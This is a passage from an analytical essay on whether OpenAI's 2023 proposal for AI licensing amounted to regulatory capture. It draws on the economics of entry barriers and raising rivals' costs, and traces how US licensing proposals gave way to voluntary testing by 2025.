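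Elizabeth Renieris, a specialist in privacy law, tweeted that Altman wanted a new agency because it "buys him lots of time to pretend they're unregulated". Setting up an agency takes years, and in the meantime a company can act as if no law applied to it. Montgomery had made a milder version of this point to Welch, warning that Congress might fail to hold companies responsible for the harms they were already causing.

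Altman's written answers that June give these two critics less support than they might have expected. He told senators that "a wide range of existing laws" already applied to AI, including OpenAI's products, so he was not claiming that the company was unregulated. He also never suggested that holding a licence should protect a company in court. He did warn that overly strict liability could lead developers to censor their models heavily, but he acknowledged that lax rules could let a company profit at society's expense. West feared what a licence would turn into, and Congress could have addressed that fear with one sentence stating that a licence is no defence against a lawsuit.

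### What the defenders could answer

When accused of trying to shut out rivals, Altman mainly pointed to the exemption he had proposed for small developers. The proposal is relevant evidence, because a company that wanted to burden startups would be unlikely to volunteer such an exemption. But it was only a promise, since nobody had drafted the law.

Another answer was that Altman meant what he said. Marcus, who had spent much of the hearing criticizing AI companies, told the senators that Altman's sincerity about his fears was "very apparent physically" to someone sitting next to him. Blumenthal, who had talked to Altman privately, agreed that Altman cared "deeply and intensely". Marcus's opinion is some evidence of sincerity because he had no reason to flatter Altman. Still, people are not very good at judging sincerity by watching someone, and Altman could sincerely fear AI and still prefer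 the remedy that suited his company.

Marcus did not treat Altman's character as a guarantee of OpenAI's conduct. In his opening statement he recalled the company's original promise to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and said that "missions drift", since seven years later OpenAI was largely beholden to Microsoft. He later told Booker that Altman's values had become clear that day, but that other people could buy such companies and do what they liked with them.

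A better reason to believe Altman's concern was sincere is that it predates OpenAI, which was founded in December 2015. In February of that year, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, a statement Blumenthal later quoted. In March, Altman called on governments to regulate its development. He therefore can't have invented the position in 2023 to protect ChatGPT, although he could have found it more useful by then.

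Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. Altman replied that he was paid enough for health insurance and had "no equity in OpenAI". If he owned no shares, he would not directly profit from a rise in their value, which rules out the crudest version of the accusation. But OpenAI still had a motive, because its investors expected a return. Even a chief executive without shares wants his company to win, if only for his reputation and influence.

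Altman's answer was also incomplete. In December 2024 he said that he had a tiny amount of OpenAI equity through an old fund of Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run, and had once held some through a fund of the venture firm Sequoia. He had mentioned neither to Kennedy. Such small indirect holdings are a poor explanation for proposing a national licensing scheme, but they weaken "no equity" as a defence. In September 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI was planning to give him a direct stake as part of a restructuring, but he did not receive one when the company completed it in October 2025.

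Some people who had no leading AI company to protect liked the idea of licences. Marcus wanted them. Josh Wallin, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, said that Altman's positions on licensing, compulsory audits and liability were "consistent with other expert assessments", though the details would matter (CNAS, 2023). Margaret Mitchell, a researcher whom Google had forced out after she co-wrote a paper on the dangers of language models, saw the appeal of licensing individual developers who train models above some threshold. She generally did not trust big technology companies to act in the public interest, and warned that regulators must choose standards that firms can't manipulate to their advantage. Her example was Clearview AI, which told police forces that its facial recognition was 100 percent accurate, a figure that experts said came from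 skewed tests.

Mitchell was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, whose chief executive had just compared licensing AI to licensing code. Her support shows that a person could want some form of licensing without expecting to profit, though it isn't evidence of why Altman wanted it.

### What would count as proof

Carpenter's own chapter in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the book he edited with Moss, sets out what somebody who alleges capture should have to show:

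1. A model of the public interest that other people can challenge, so that "away from the public interest" has a definite meaning.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Action by the industry, with the intent to bring about that shift, that could plausibly have caused it.

The critics of 2023 would have struggled to meet the first requirement because they disagreed about what the public interest was. Delangue cared most about open access to AI, West about liability for present harms, and Marcus about safety review. A strict licence might serve Marcus's aim but damage Delangue's. Before calling the result capture, either man would have to defend his own aim as the right one, or at least explain how to weigh it against the others.

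The second requirement could not be met that year. Congress had not passed a licensing law, so there was no policy that OpenAI could have distorted, and anyone could allege at most an attempt. A later rule could meet the requirement, and so could an industry's defeat of a rule that the public needed.

On the third point, Altman's testimony was an action, but Graham and Marcus had raised the idea of an agency before he did. To show that OpenAI caused a later law, a critic would need evidence such as draft text that the company supplied, meetings followed by changes to a bill, or internal messages about competitors.

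Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, in which an industry distorts a rule that still does more good than harm. A licensing requirement might help OpenAI against its rivals and still benefit the public overall. If the capture were weak, that would be a reason to try fixing the law before repealing it.

OpenAI's intent is the hardest part to establish, and the 2023 record fits at least four explanations. The company may have been trying to entrench itself, or it may have been sincerely concerned. It may have endorsed rules because they were popular and unlikely to pass. Or it may have believed in licences in 2023 and later sincerely changed its mind. Each explanation leads to different expectations about what the company would do next.

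| Explanation | A bill that would bind OpenAI's own models | A bill that would mostly burden smaller or open-weight developers | As a bill gets closer to passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking entrenchment | Supports it if rivals would find it harder to comply, and otherwise tries to weaken it | Supports it and resists exemptions | Works harder to get it passed |
| Sincere concern | Accepts the costs, while perhaps arguing over details | Asks for exemptions, except where small models are dangerous too | Keeps supporting it and helps to improve the text |
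| Cheap support | Praises the aim and objects to the bill | Makes little effort either way | Moves from support to opposition |
| Honest change of mind | Supports such bills at first, then opposes them and explains why | Drops its support for these as well | Changes position when the evidence changes, whatever the bill's chances |

A company could praise regulation in a speech, or support a mild rule it already follows, under any of the four explanations. The most informative cases are those where the explanations imply different conduct, such as a bill that would cost OpenAI more than its rivals. A company seeking to entrench itself should oppose that bill, while a sincerely worried one should accept it. A bill that is about to become law separates sincere concern from support offered only because it seems safe, since only then does endorsing it put the company at risk.

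An honest change of mind is harder to distinguish from support that committed the company to nothing, since both begin with praise and end with opposition. The change is more likely to be honest if it follows a new finding and the company openly says it used to think otherwise, and less likely if it comes in the week a committee schedules a vote. The company should also apply its stated reason consistently, even when that is inconvenient. For example, a company that rejects licences because nobody can yet test models reliably should not keep asking for rules against its competitors that rely on the same tests.

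Opposition to a single bill can't prove that OpenAI's call for regulation was insincere, because a sincere supporter of regulation may think a bill is badly written or that Congress should act instead of a state. OpenAI's response to amendments would be better evidence. If the sponsors fix what it objected to and it then supports the bill, the objection was probably real. If it raises a new objection after each fix, it is behaving like the industries Blumenthal described.

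## How could a licence protect OpenAI, and did this proposal have that shape?

Whether a licence would have protected OpenAI from competitors is a separate question from whether OpenAI wanted that protection. Economists have described several ways a rule can protect an established firm, mostly by studying airlines, trucks and oil refineries. They attribute the protection to particular features of a licence, so what Altman and OpenAI proposed can be checked for those features.

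### Why a firm might prefer entry rules to money

US quotas on oil imports were costing Americans $5 billion a year or more. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler reckoned that the refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. They didn't ask for cash because, unlike a quota for existing firms, it would have attracted new companies, which would have taken a share.

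He hypothesised from this that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. He pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Trucking companies needed a federal licence to carry freight between states, and the number of licensed carriers fell for decades while freight grew immensely. Companies still filed more than 5,000 applications for new licences each year.

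Stigler thought industries would also use the state against substitutes, as butter producers did against margarine. In the early 1930s, railroads were losing short-distance freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000-pound loads if they served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Across the states, weight limits were looser where railroads carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks, where farmers owned more trucks, and where roads were better. Together these three factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Preventing road damage is a good public reason to limit a truck's weight, so Stigler's evidence shows private and public interests shaping the same rule.

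Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* points out that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". A retrospective in ProMarket says that his best-known claim, that industry as a rule acquires regulation for its own benefit, goes too far. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes a later, less absolute version by the economist Sam Peltzman, in which a rule can be good for health or safety on balance and still favour large firms. Peltzman's examples are the FDA's drug trials, which established companies can afford more easily, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, whose costs led many smaller banks to leave the market.

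Two limits that Stigler put on his theory matter for AI. First, small firms usually get more out of regulation than their market share would suggest, because they have political strength. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they processed and the largest only 3.8%. Altman's offer to spare startups is therefore less reassuring than it looks, since an industry that wants a rule may have to offer its smaller members favourable terms to win their support. Second, some activities are too hard to police. An AI developer would gain little from a licence if its customers could download a free model that was nearly as good, just as a bus company gains little from one if its passengers can share private cars.

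### How a rule can hurt rivals more than the leader

A leading firm can also benefit from a rule that lets its competitors stay in business but makes them less efficient. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compare this with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its rivals fail. The large firm loses money now for a gain that may never come, whereas raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if no rival closes. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. In AI, such a standard might be a set of safety tests that the leader already runs.

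Their model has one dominant firm and many small rivals that take the market price as given. A rule raises the rivals' marginal cost, which is the cost of supplying one more unit. They supply less, and the price rises. If the dominant firm keeps its own output the same, the rise in price works out as:

Δp = ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × η)]

Here ΔMC is the increase in the rivals' marginal cost and σ is the dominant firm's market share. ε measures how readily customers buy less when the price rises, and η measures how readily the rivals produce more. The dominant firm profits if the price increase, Δp, is larger than the increase in its own average cost. Suppose it has half the market (σ = 0.5), with ε = 0.5 and η = 1. The price then rises by half of the rivals' extra cost. A rule that costs them $10 a unit raises the price by $5, so the dominant firm profits if the rule costs it less than $5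 a unit.

A leading firm can gain from a rule even if its costs rise as much as its rivals' do. If entry barriers protect the industry and customers will pay almost anything for the product, a rule that raises every firm's costs equally can raise the price by more than it raises average cost. So the fact that OpenAI would also have had to pay for a licence is not a complete defence.

Most of the cost of an AI licence would probably be fixed. A developer would pay for tests, auditors and lawyers once for each model, however many customers the model had. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that the traditional theory of raising rivals' costs was about variable costs, which grow with output. A fixed cost does not make it more expensive to serve the next customer, so in Salop and Scheffman's model it helps the leading firm only by driving some rivals out or deterring others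 from entering. To harm competition, a licence would have to be expensive relative to the budget of a firm that would otherwise have been a serious competitor.

### Why sincere people might help

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how such rules win enough support to pass, using laws that close bars on Sundays as its example. In 2023, Andreessen borrowed its comparison to bootleggers and Baptists. Yandle had joined the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 expecting to teach regulators some economics, but he found that many already knew quite a bit. Some of the industry representatives he met were afraid that he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules.

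The R Street Institute also casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. Yandle's original account has a third party, the regulators, who are content because the law is simple to administer. They prefer uniform rules because those are cheaper to enforce and leave fewer decisions to get wrong. So even without lobbying from OpenAI, an AI agency could give every applicant the same long list of tests, which the smallest applicants would find hardest to complete.

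Yandle's account also suggests that a bad licence would be hard to repeal, because the safety advocates and the protected companies would both defend it.

### An illustrative example

Suppose complying with a licence costs every developer $20 million a year, whatever its size. This figure and the three developers in the table are invented. The last column shows what happens if Congress exempts any developer that spends less than $100 million a year.

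| Developer's annual spending | Compliance cost as a share of spending | The same, with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 1% | 1% |
| $100 million | 20% | 20% |
| $10 million | 200% | 0% |

The exemption spares the smallest developers from having to close or stay out of the market, but the burden then falls hardest on a mid-sized developer that has just reached the threshold. That is the company most likely to threaten the leader within a few years. A developer spending $99 million would have to find another $21 million to increase its real budget by $1 million, because the other $20 million would go on compliance. It might decide to stop growing or sell itself to a larger company. An exemption for startups that don't threaten the leader can therefore still leave the leader protected from its closest challengers.

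If the exemption covered every developer with a budget below $1 billion, one just above that threshold would pay 2% of its budget, which is a nuisance but hardly a barrier. Lowering the fixed cost would also help. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) recommends free compliance software, grants for academic and non-profit developers, trial schemes for startups, and duties that grow with a model's capability. If shared software and testing cut the bill from $20 million to $2 million, the middle developer would pay 2% of its budget instead of 20%.

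Waiting for a licence also costs money. If the agency takes six months to decide, and half of each developer's spending goes on staff and computers that it has to keep paying for in the meantime, the wait costs the largest developer $500 million and the middle one $25 million. That is a quarter of annual spending for both, whereas the compliance cost takes a larger share from the smaller firm. But the largest developer can keep selling its previous model during the wait, while a newcomer has nothing to sell until it gets its first licence. Including compliance, the newcomer needs $45 million before its first customer pays.

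A review could take longer than six months. Guha and colleagues cite figures showing that the FDA's median review of a new drug took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992, and 10.1 months for standard applications in 2018. Researchers found that the agency may have saved time partly by relying on less evidence. A ten-month review could take up most of an AI model's commercial life.

Licensing delays can also hurt the leading company. If only models more capable than any yet approved need a licence, the leader has to wait for approval while its competitors catch up without having to apply. OpenAI's June 2023 comment to the NTIA described roughly this kind of threshold.

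### The threshold

A licence that begins at a fixed level of capability will reach smaller developers over time, because building a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan noted in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (AI as Normal Technology, June 2023) that training an image-recognition system to the same standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. If language models followed the same path, one that cost $100 million to train would cost about $2.3 million seven years later, and a $20 million licence would cost almost nine times as much as the training. The licence would then keep out almost everyone except the largest companies, even if it had burdened only those companies when Congress passed it.

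As methods improve, capable models fall below a fixed compute threshold, which is good for competition but bad for safety. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) adds that some newer models improve by using more compute when they answer a question, which a threshold based on training does not count. It suggests that regulators may need to look more at capabilities.

If the licensing threshold rose as the most advanced models improved, companies behind the frontier would not need a licence. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous after a stronger one appears. The June version of OpenAI's proposal therefore exempted only models no more capable than those "previously shown to be safe", which is a sensible condition if someone can apply it.

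### The tests and the power to refuse

Yandle mentions that thirteenth-century London weavers obtained a clause in Magna Carta requiring all cloth in the kingdom to match London's dimensions. A leading AI developer could benefit in the same way if an agency adopted its testing methods as the standard. The developer would already have the staff and software, while competitors would have to adopt its methods, perhaps in place of better ones of their own. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that companies that call for rules often help to write them, and that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, resources are concentrated and the industry knows more than its regulator. AI met all three conditions in 2023. The risk also exists outside the technology industry. Guha and colleagues cite research linking lobbying by physicians' groups to a higher chance that a state will require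 licences for health-care occupations.

The agency's discretion matters as much as its tests. Airlines and truckers once needed a certificate of "convenience and necessity", which let officials ask whether the public needed another company. An AI licence would be much less dangerous to competition if the law entitled every developer that passed the tests to one by a fixed date, with a right to appeal. In the US, a vaccine maker knows in detail what it has to submit, while officials decide some export licences case by case. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that procedural due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment by officials, requires the government to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. That would limit how casually an agency could take a licence away.

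Unpublished criteria are worse still, because a newcomer cannot prepare for them. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) describes a federal framework that the administration had not published as of October 2026. It was also unclear at that time which models the framework covered.

### Duties that money cannot meet

In the worked example, a developer with enough money can always comply. With other duties, money may not be enough. Suppose a licence requires its holder to withdraw a model when the agency revokes permission, to monitor how people use it, or to correct its safeguards after release. A company that runs its model as an online service can do all three. The developer of an open-weight model cannot, because other people hold the copies. No grant or fee exemption would change that, so the licence amounts to a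 ban for that developer.

This makes open-weight models AI's closest equivalent to Stigler's trucks. They are a cheap substitute for what OpenAI sells, and a safety rule could suppress them without mentioning them. They have also become more commercially important since 2023. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* says that Chinese laboratories were the global default for open-weight AI by October 2026, and proposes legal protection for American developers who release such models.

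But there is a real safety reason to treat open-weight models differently. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2023), in *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that anyone with the right technical background, such as a graduate student in computer science, can remove an open model's safety restrictions and optimize it for harm. They also acknowledge that openness lets outsiders examine a model and spreads influence beyond the big companies. A law could account for both points by imposing duties before release. A developer would have to show what a malicious user could do with the model after removing its safeguards, and could publish it if that was not much worse than what the user could do with tools already available. Some models would fail this test, but open-weight developers could comply with it, whereas they could never comply with a requirement to recall a released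 model.

### Scoring the 2023 proposal

The table applies these features to what Altman and OpenAI said between May and July 2023.

| Feature | When it entrenches | What they proposed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the threshold starts | It catches fast followers | A line above existing models, with no number, and lighter rules for startups | Against entrenchment, if Congress had set it that high |
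| Whether it moves | It stays still while training gets cheaper | A compute line that would change over time, or a line tied to models already shown to be safe | Against entrenchment |
| Who writes the tests | The leader's own methods become the standard | A broad range of experts, with independent auditors, but no agreed tests | Too vague to score |
| Discretion to refuse | Officials can reject or delay a developer that has passed | A power to revoke, with no deadline, appeal or right to a licence | Too vague to score |
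| Open-weight models | The holder must control the model after release | Freedom below the threshold, and above it a revocable licence | Towards entrenchment |

On this evidence, the proposal was not a classic entry barrier. It contained nothing like a limit on the number of airlines, and a company trying to stop its nearest followers would want something close to the opposite of a high, moving threshold. The proposal clearly pointed towards protection only for open-weight models at the frontier, whose developers might have been unable to obtain a licence that officials could revoke. Depending on the tests and how much discretion officials had, the licence could have protected OpenAI or not. OpenAI left others to settle both, at a time when it would have been among the experts they consulted.

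How much a licence would protect OpenAI depends on what else keeps newcomers out. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observes that if the cost of frontier models keeps rising towards hundreds of billions of dollars, cost alone will leave them in very few hands. A $20 million licence would then be almost irrelevant to competition. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, considers the market's structure unsettled and describes two scenarios in which a newcomer needs little capital and two in which it needs a lot. A licence would harm competition most in the first two, because the paperwork could become the main remaining barrier.

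### The case against licensing, and the reply

Kapoor and Narayanan think licensing would fail even as a safety measure. Malicious developers would ignore it, and catching them would require more and more surveillance of data centres as training became cheaper. They estimated that Falcon, one of the most capable open language models of the time, could be trained in two months on 384 specialized chips for less than $1 million. Licensing only the most powerful models might be easier to enforce, but they think it would help for a few years at most.

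They also argue that concentration is a safety risk. If thousands of applications rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in the model can exploit all of them. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, a person it misjudges may be rejected everywhere. And the few licensed companies could dismiss their critics as outsiders who don't understand the technology.

The claim that nobody can enforce a licence is in some tension with the claim that it would hand the market to a few companies. Both could be true if the licence stopped law-abiding competitors but not criminals. That would be a bad outcome, but it would at least keep dangerous models out of ordinary commerce. "A few years" may also matter more than it sounds. If a new model made it much easier to attack computer networks, defenders could use the time to repair them.

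Guha and colleagues are also doubtful about licensing, but for different reasons. They expect the number of models that qualify for a licence to grow, which could overwhelm the agency. They also warn that American demand for AI could tempt overseas developers to evade the licence, and that the government would struggle to stop them. Restricting access could also make it harder for users to find and expose a model's faults. They think these side effects would probably be worse under licensing than under disclosure or registration. Still, their evidence from other fields is mixed. Studies of previously unregulated health-care occupations found that the quality of service improved after licensing, while other research found that stricter requirements brought diminishing returns. Their main example of a barrier to entry is the pharmaceutical industry, where one study put the median cost of each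 new product at $1.141 billion. That figure overstates the cost of approval because it covers all research and development, including work that a careful company would do without a regulator.

Supporters of licensing reply that, of the tools usually proposed, only a licence lets the government stop a model before it harms anyone. A court acts after the harm and cannot collect more than the company owns, which would be far too little after a pandemic. Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, wrote in July 2023 that self-regulation and civil liability "will not be sufficient" for frontier models.

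They were nevertheless unsure that the next generation of models would warrant a licence. They wanted compulsory risk assessments, outside scrutiny and security standards, and thought these might be enough. Like a licence, these duties apply before release, and a developer that ignored them could face a penalty. Only a licence, however, makes the developer wait for an official's approval, which helps a good deal if the official can recognize a dangerous model but very little if not.

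Daniel Carpenter, who helped to define capture, and Carson Ezell examined this problem in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), which considers approval regulation, where a government licence depends on the results of required experiments. They found that it suits frontier AI poorly in several respects. The product is hard to define, and its harms are too uncertain for anyone to give them reliable probabilities. Testers of a general-purpose model have to look for harms that nobody may have thought of yet, whereas a drug trial can count how many patients have a heart attack.

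Entrenchment is only one way an industry can benefit from policy, and perhaps not the most likely. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts, who were mainly concerned that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured certain goals over others. Fifteen of them said that industry exerts influence through agenda-setting, which means shaping which problems lawmakers discuss. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, blame the concentration of today's technology markets partly on the government's failure to regulate search engines, app stores and cloud computing. Critics fear that a new expert agency would entrench large companies, but they want Congress to create one because they argue that these companies became entrenched without it.

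## What became of the licensing idea in Washington between 2023 and 2025?

Congress never passed a licensing law for AI. It came closest in September 2023, when two senators made licensing the first item in a plan for legislation. The idea then lost support to voluntary testing. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that a government approval process would be "disastrous".

### How researchers ranked licensing

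Two months after Altman's first testimony, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) set out how a government could move from voluntary standards to a licence. Four of the 24 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation, including two of the six lead authors. The paper includes a note that neither the authors nor their employers necessarily endorsed every claim, so it isn't a statement of OpenAI policy. But its four precedents for licensing, from air travel to banking, are the same ones Altman gave senators that June.

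They thought governments could start straight away on safety standards and on collecting information from developers. To make developers follow the standards, they describe three options, from the mildest to the strictest:

1. Self-regulation, in which developers adopt the standards voluntarily and outside bodies certify them. The authors expected this to be too weak for frontier models.
2. A supervisory authority that can demand information, inspect sites, name offenders, fine them and, in very bad cases, bar them from the market. It punishes a developer after the developer has broken a rule.
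3. A licence to release a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one.

Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licences for "the highest-risk AI activities", where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk, but that regulators should assume the next generation might be dangerous enough to regulate. They treated licensing as closer to a last resort, whereas Altman had put a licensing agency first when Kennedy asked him for reforms. By their reasoning, a supporter could fairly drop the idea later if the danger turned out smaller than expected or milder rules were working.

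A development licence might require good security and a risk assessment before each training run. Theft and leaks were a practical concern. Within a week of Meta announcing LLaMA in February 2023, users had posted the model's weights online in breach of Meta's terms. The paper notes that the United States already regulates some research before there is a product. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections.

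Anderljung and colleagues, who included OpenAI staff, also warn of regulatory capture, the danger that critics saw in Altman's proposal. To protect an agency that lacks expertise, they suggest involving many interest groups in writing the rules, relying on independent experts and making officials wait before they take jobs with companies they regulated. They write that even an expert agency can increase the power of incumbents, and they propose subsidies to help smaller developers comply.

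### Promises, then a framework

On 21 July 2023 OpenAI and six other companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, announced voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test their models before release, protect unreleased model weights from theft, share information about risks and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Independent experts would do part of the testing, according to DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023). Several of the promises covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and the others already on the market. The companies intended to keep all the commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect.

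Altman got two of the three parts of his plan, the tests and the outside checks, but not the licence. A company that released a model after it failed a test would have broken a promise, which might bring bad publicity or perhaps a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission.

Blumenthal and Hawley wanted more than promises, and early in September they published a framework whose first item was a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body. It would cover companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, according to the text from Blumenthal's office. To hold a licence, a developer would have to maintain programmes for managing risk, testing before deployment, governing its data and reporting harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants, and state attorneys general might share enforcement.

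The senators' plan resembled Altman's, but he wanted to license only models more powerful than existing ones, while they named OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example of what the licence should cover. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) described the plan as restricting work on such models to licensed companies. Altman had also said that a model should pass specific tests before release, whereas the senators' one-page outline required developers to have a testing programme but set no pass mark. A large company could meet that condition with paperwork, which is roughly what Sarah Myers West had feared. But the framework also covered facial recognition, which she and other critics had accused Altman's plan of ignoring, and it would have let people sue over harms.

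At a hearing on 12 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed the framework and called for an independent agency. "Let's require licenses for advanced AI models and uses in high-risk scenarios," he said, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, accepted that some high-risk services could need stricter licensing. But he said that no nation or company controlled "a chokepoint to AI development", a claim in tension with Altman's argument in May that American control over chips would give the United States leverage. Nvidia had an interest in discouraging limits on who could buy its chips.

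OpenAI had no witness at that hearing. The next day, Altman attended a closed forum with Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader. Schumer said afterwards that everyone in the room had raised a hand when he asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI, but this didn't commit anyone to the framework. Judging by his earlier statements, Altman would probably have welcomed the framework's agency and objected to its threshold.

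Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of 2023. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still listed the framework as a proposal a year later. Blumenthal still supported the framework then, and Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of a hearing with AI company insiders records him again naming licensing among its principles.

Two other senators, Republican Todd Young and Democrat Maria Cantwell, planned a bill to license the deployment of advanced models, according to IAPP's *US senators to introduce legislation creating licensing regime for advanced AI systems*. But the bill with Young that Cantwell described in May 2025 was about technical standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal body that mostly issues voluntary guidance. Even that bill had stalled after clearing her committee.

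### The reporting duty and its repeal

Without waiting for Congress, President Biden issued an executive order on 30 October 2023 that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require reports from developers of the most powerful models. They had to tell the government about their training plans, their security and the results of their red-team tests. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which was more than outside researchers thought OpenAI had used for GPT-4. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10²³.

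This was a form of registration that involved some disclosure to officials but gave them no power to block a release. It was close to what OpenAI had suggested in June 2023 for large training runs.

OpenAI also agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, early access to its models for testing. Before they signed the agreement in August 2024, the Office of Senator Warren (2024) asked Altman in a published letter whether the institute would be able to "delay or halt the release of a model". The institute got access to models before and after release, but no power to block them. The letter compared Altman's call for testing before release with reports about OpenAI's conduct, including reports that Microsoft had tried out GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022 before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model, and that a former employee had described later safety work as "rushed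 and not very solid". If those reports were right, they supported the case for outside enforcement, because OpenAI had not always followed its own approval process.

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He soon replaced it with one whose stated policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Nearly all federal oversight of frontier models was now voluntary.

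### What OpenAI asked for in March 2025

The new administration invited proposals for an AI Action Plan, and OpenAI replied on 13 March. Its submission, signed by Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, proposed a federal office, perhaps a reworked AI Safety Institute, that would work with companies on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". The office would test models, help develop standards for national security risks and give companies classified information about threats. The submission did not ask the government to require a licence or restore the reporting duty.

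In exchange, participating companies would get easier routes to government contracts, protection from some liability, and preemption of state rules on frontier model security. Lehane's example of such a rule was SB 1047, a California bill the governor vetoed in 2024. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025) described the trade as relief from state rules in return for voluntary access to models.

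Lehane justified this partly by citing "781 and counting" AI-related bills in the states. That count overstates the problem his specific request addressed, since he asked for preemption of laws on frontier model security, and states were also considering bills on many other uses of AI. Elsewhere he asked for relief from the whole patchwork of state laws, so the scope of his request was unclear. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) read the request broadly and suggested that federal preemption could instantly eliminate all of the pending bills.

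In 2023, critics accused OpenAI of wanting strict rules to keep competitors out. The submission gives little support to that accusation, because in it OpenAI asked for fewer binding rules and proposed a protected testing scheme, or "sandbox", for startups. It better fits the other complaint, that an industry uses its influence to weaken regulation. A company could decline the federal tests without penalty, and accepting them would exempt it from state laws that might have been compulsory.

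### "I think that would be disastrous"

By April 2025, Altman had begun to drop the licensing proposal in public. At the TED conference on 11 April, the interviewer Chris Anderson asked whether he still believed in a safety agency that licensed AI projects. Altman said he had learned more about how the government works and no longer thought it was "quite the right policy proposal", according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of OpenAI's Sam Altman on the Future of AI*. He still wanted outside safety tests for very advanced models, but thought the companies might design the system.

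Four weeks later, Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee (transcript in Lima-Strong, 2025). Ted Cruz, the chairman, asked how harmful it would be to copy the European Union and create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous." The table compares his 2025 statements with those from May 2023.

| Subject | May 2023 | April and May 2025 |
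|---|---|---|
| Government permission | He wanted "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" | "I think that would be disastrous" |
| Safety standards | "I would create a set of safety standards" | "I am nervous about standards being set too early" |
| Outside testing | Independent audits of whether a model met the standards | Outside testers are "a critical part" of OpenAI's process |
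| What might go wrong | "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong" | Of policy: "I'm more afraid that it could go too far" |

Cruz's question was loaded, and few witnesses would defend a process that the chairman had just called heavy-handed. A licence limited to a handful of frontier models might be lighter than what Cruz had in mind. That distinction had been central to Altman's case in 2023, but he did not draw it in his answer. He mostly said that AI systems depend on computing power, algorithms and data, and that American companies would fall behind if rules restricted their training data or they could not build enough infrastructure. Those concerns do not explain what is wrong with checking a finished model before its release.

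He gave a more relevant reason later, when Senator Eric Schmitt asked what had gone wrong in Europe. He said OpenAI had to launch some products there months late because of the long process before it could release a model. Such delays are a real drawback of prior approval, and they would affect users as well as OpenAI.

Altman still supported some regulation. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was sufficient, Altman said no, and that "some policy is good". He then compared AI to air travel, where passengers don't think about doing the safety testing themselves. This was an odd example for an opponent of prior approval, because an airliner needs a government certificate before it can carry passengers, and Altman had used air travel as a precedent for licensing in 2023.

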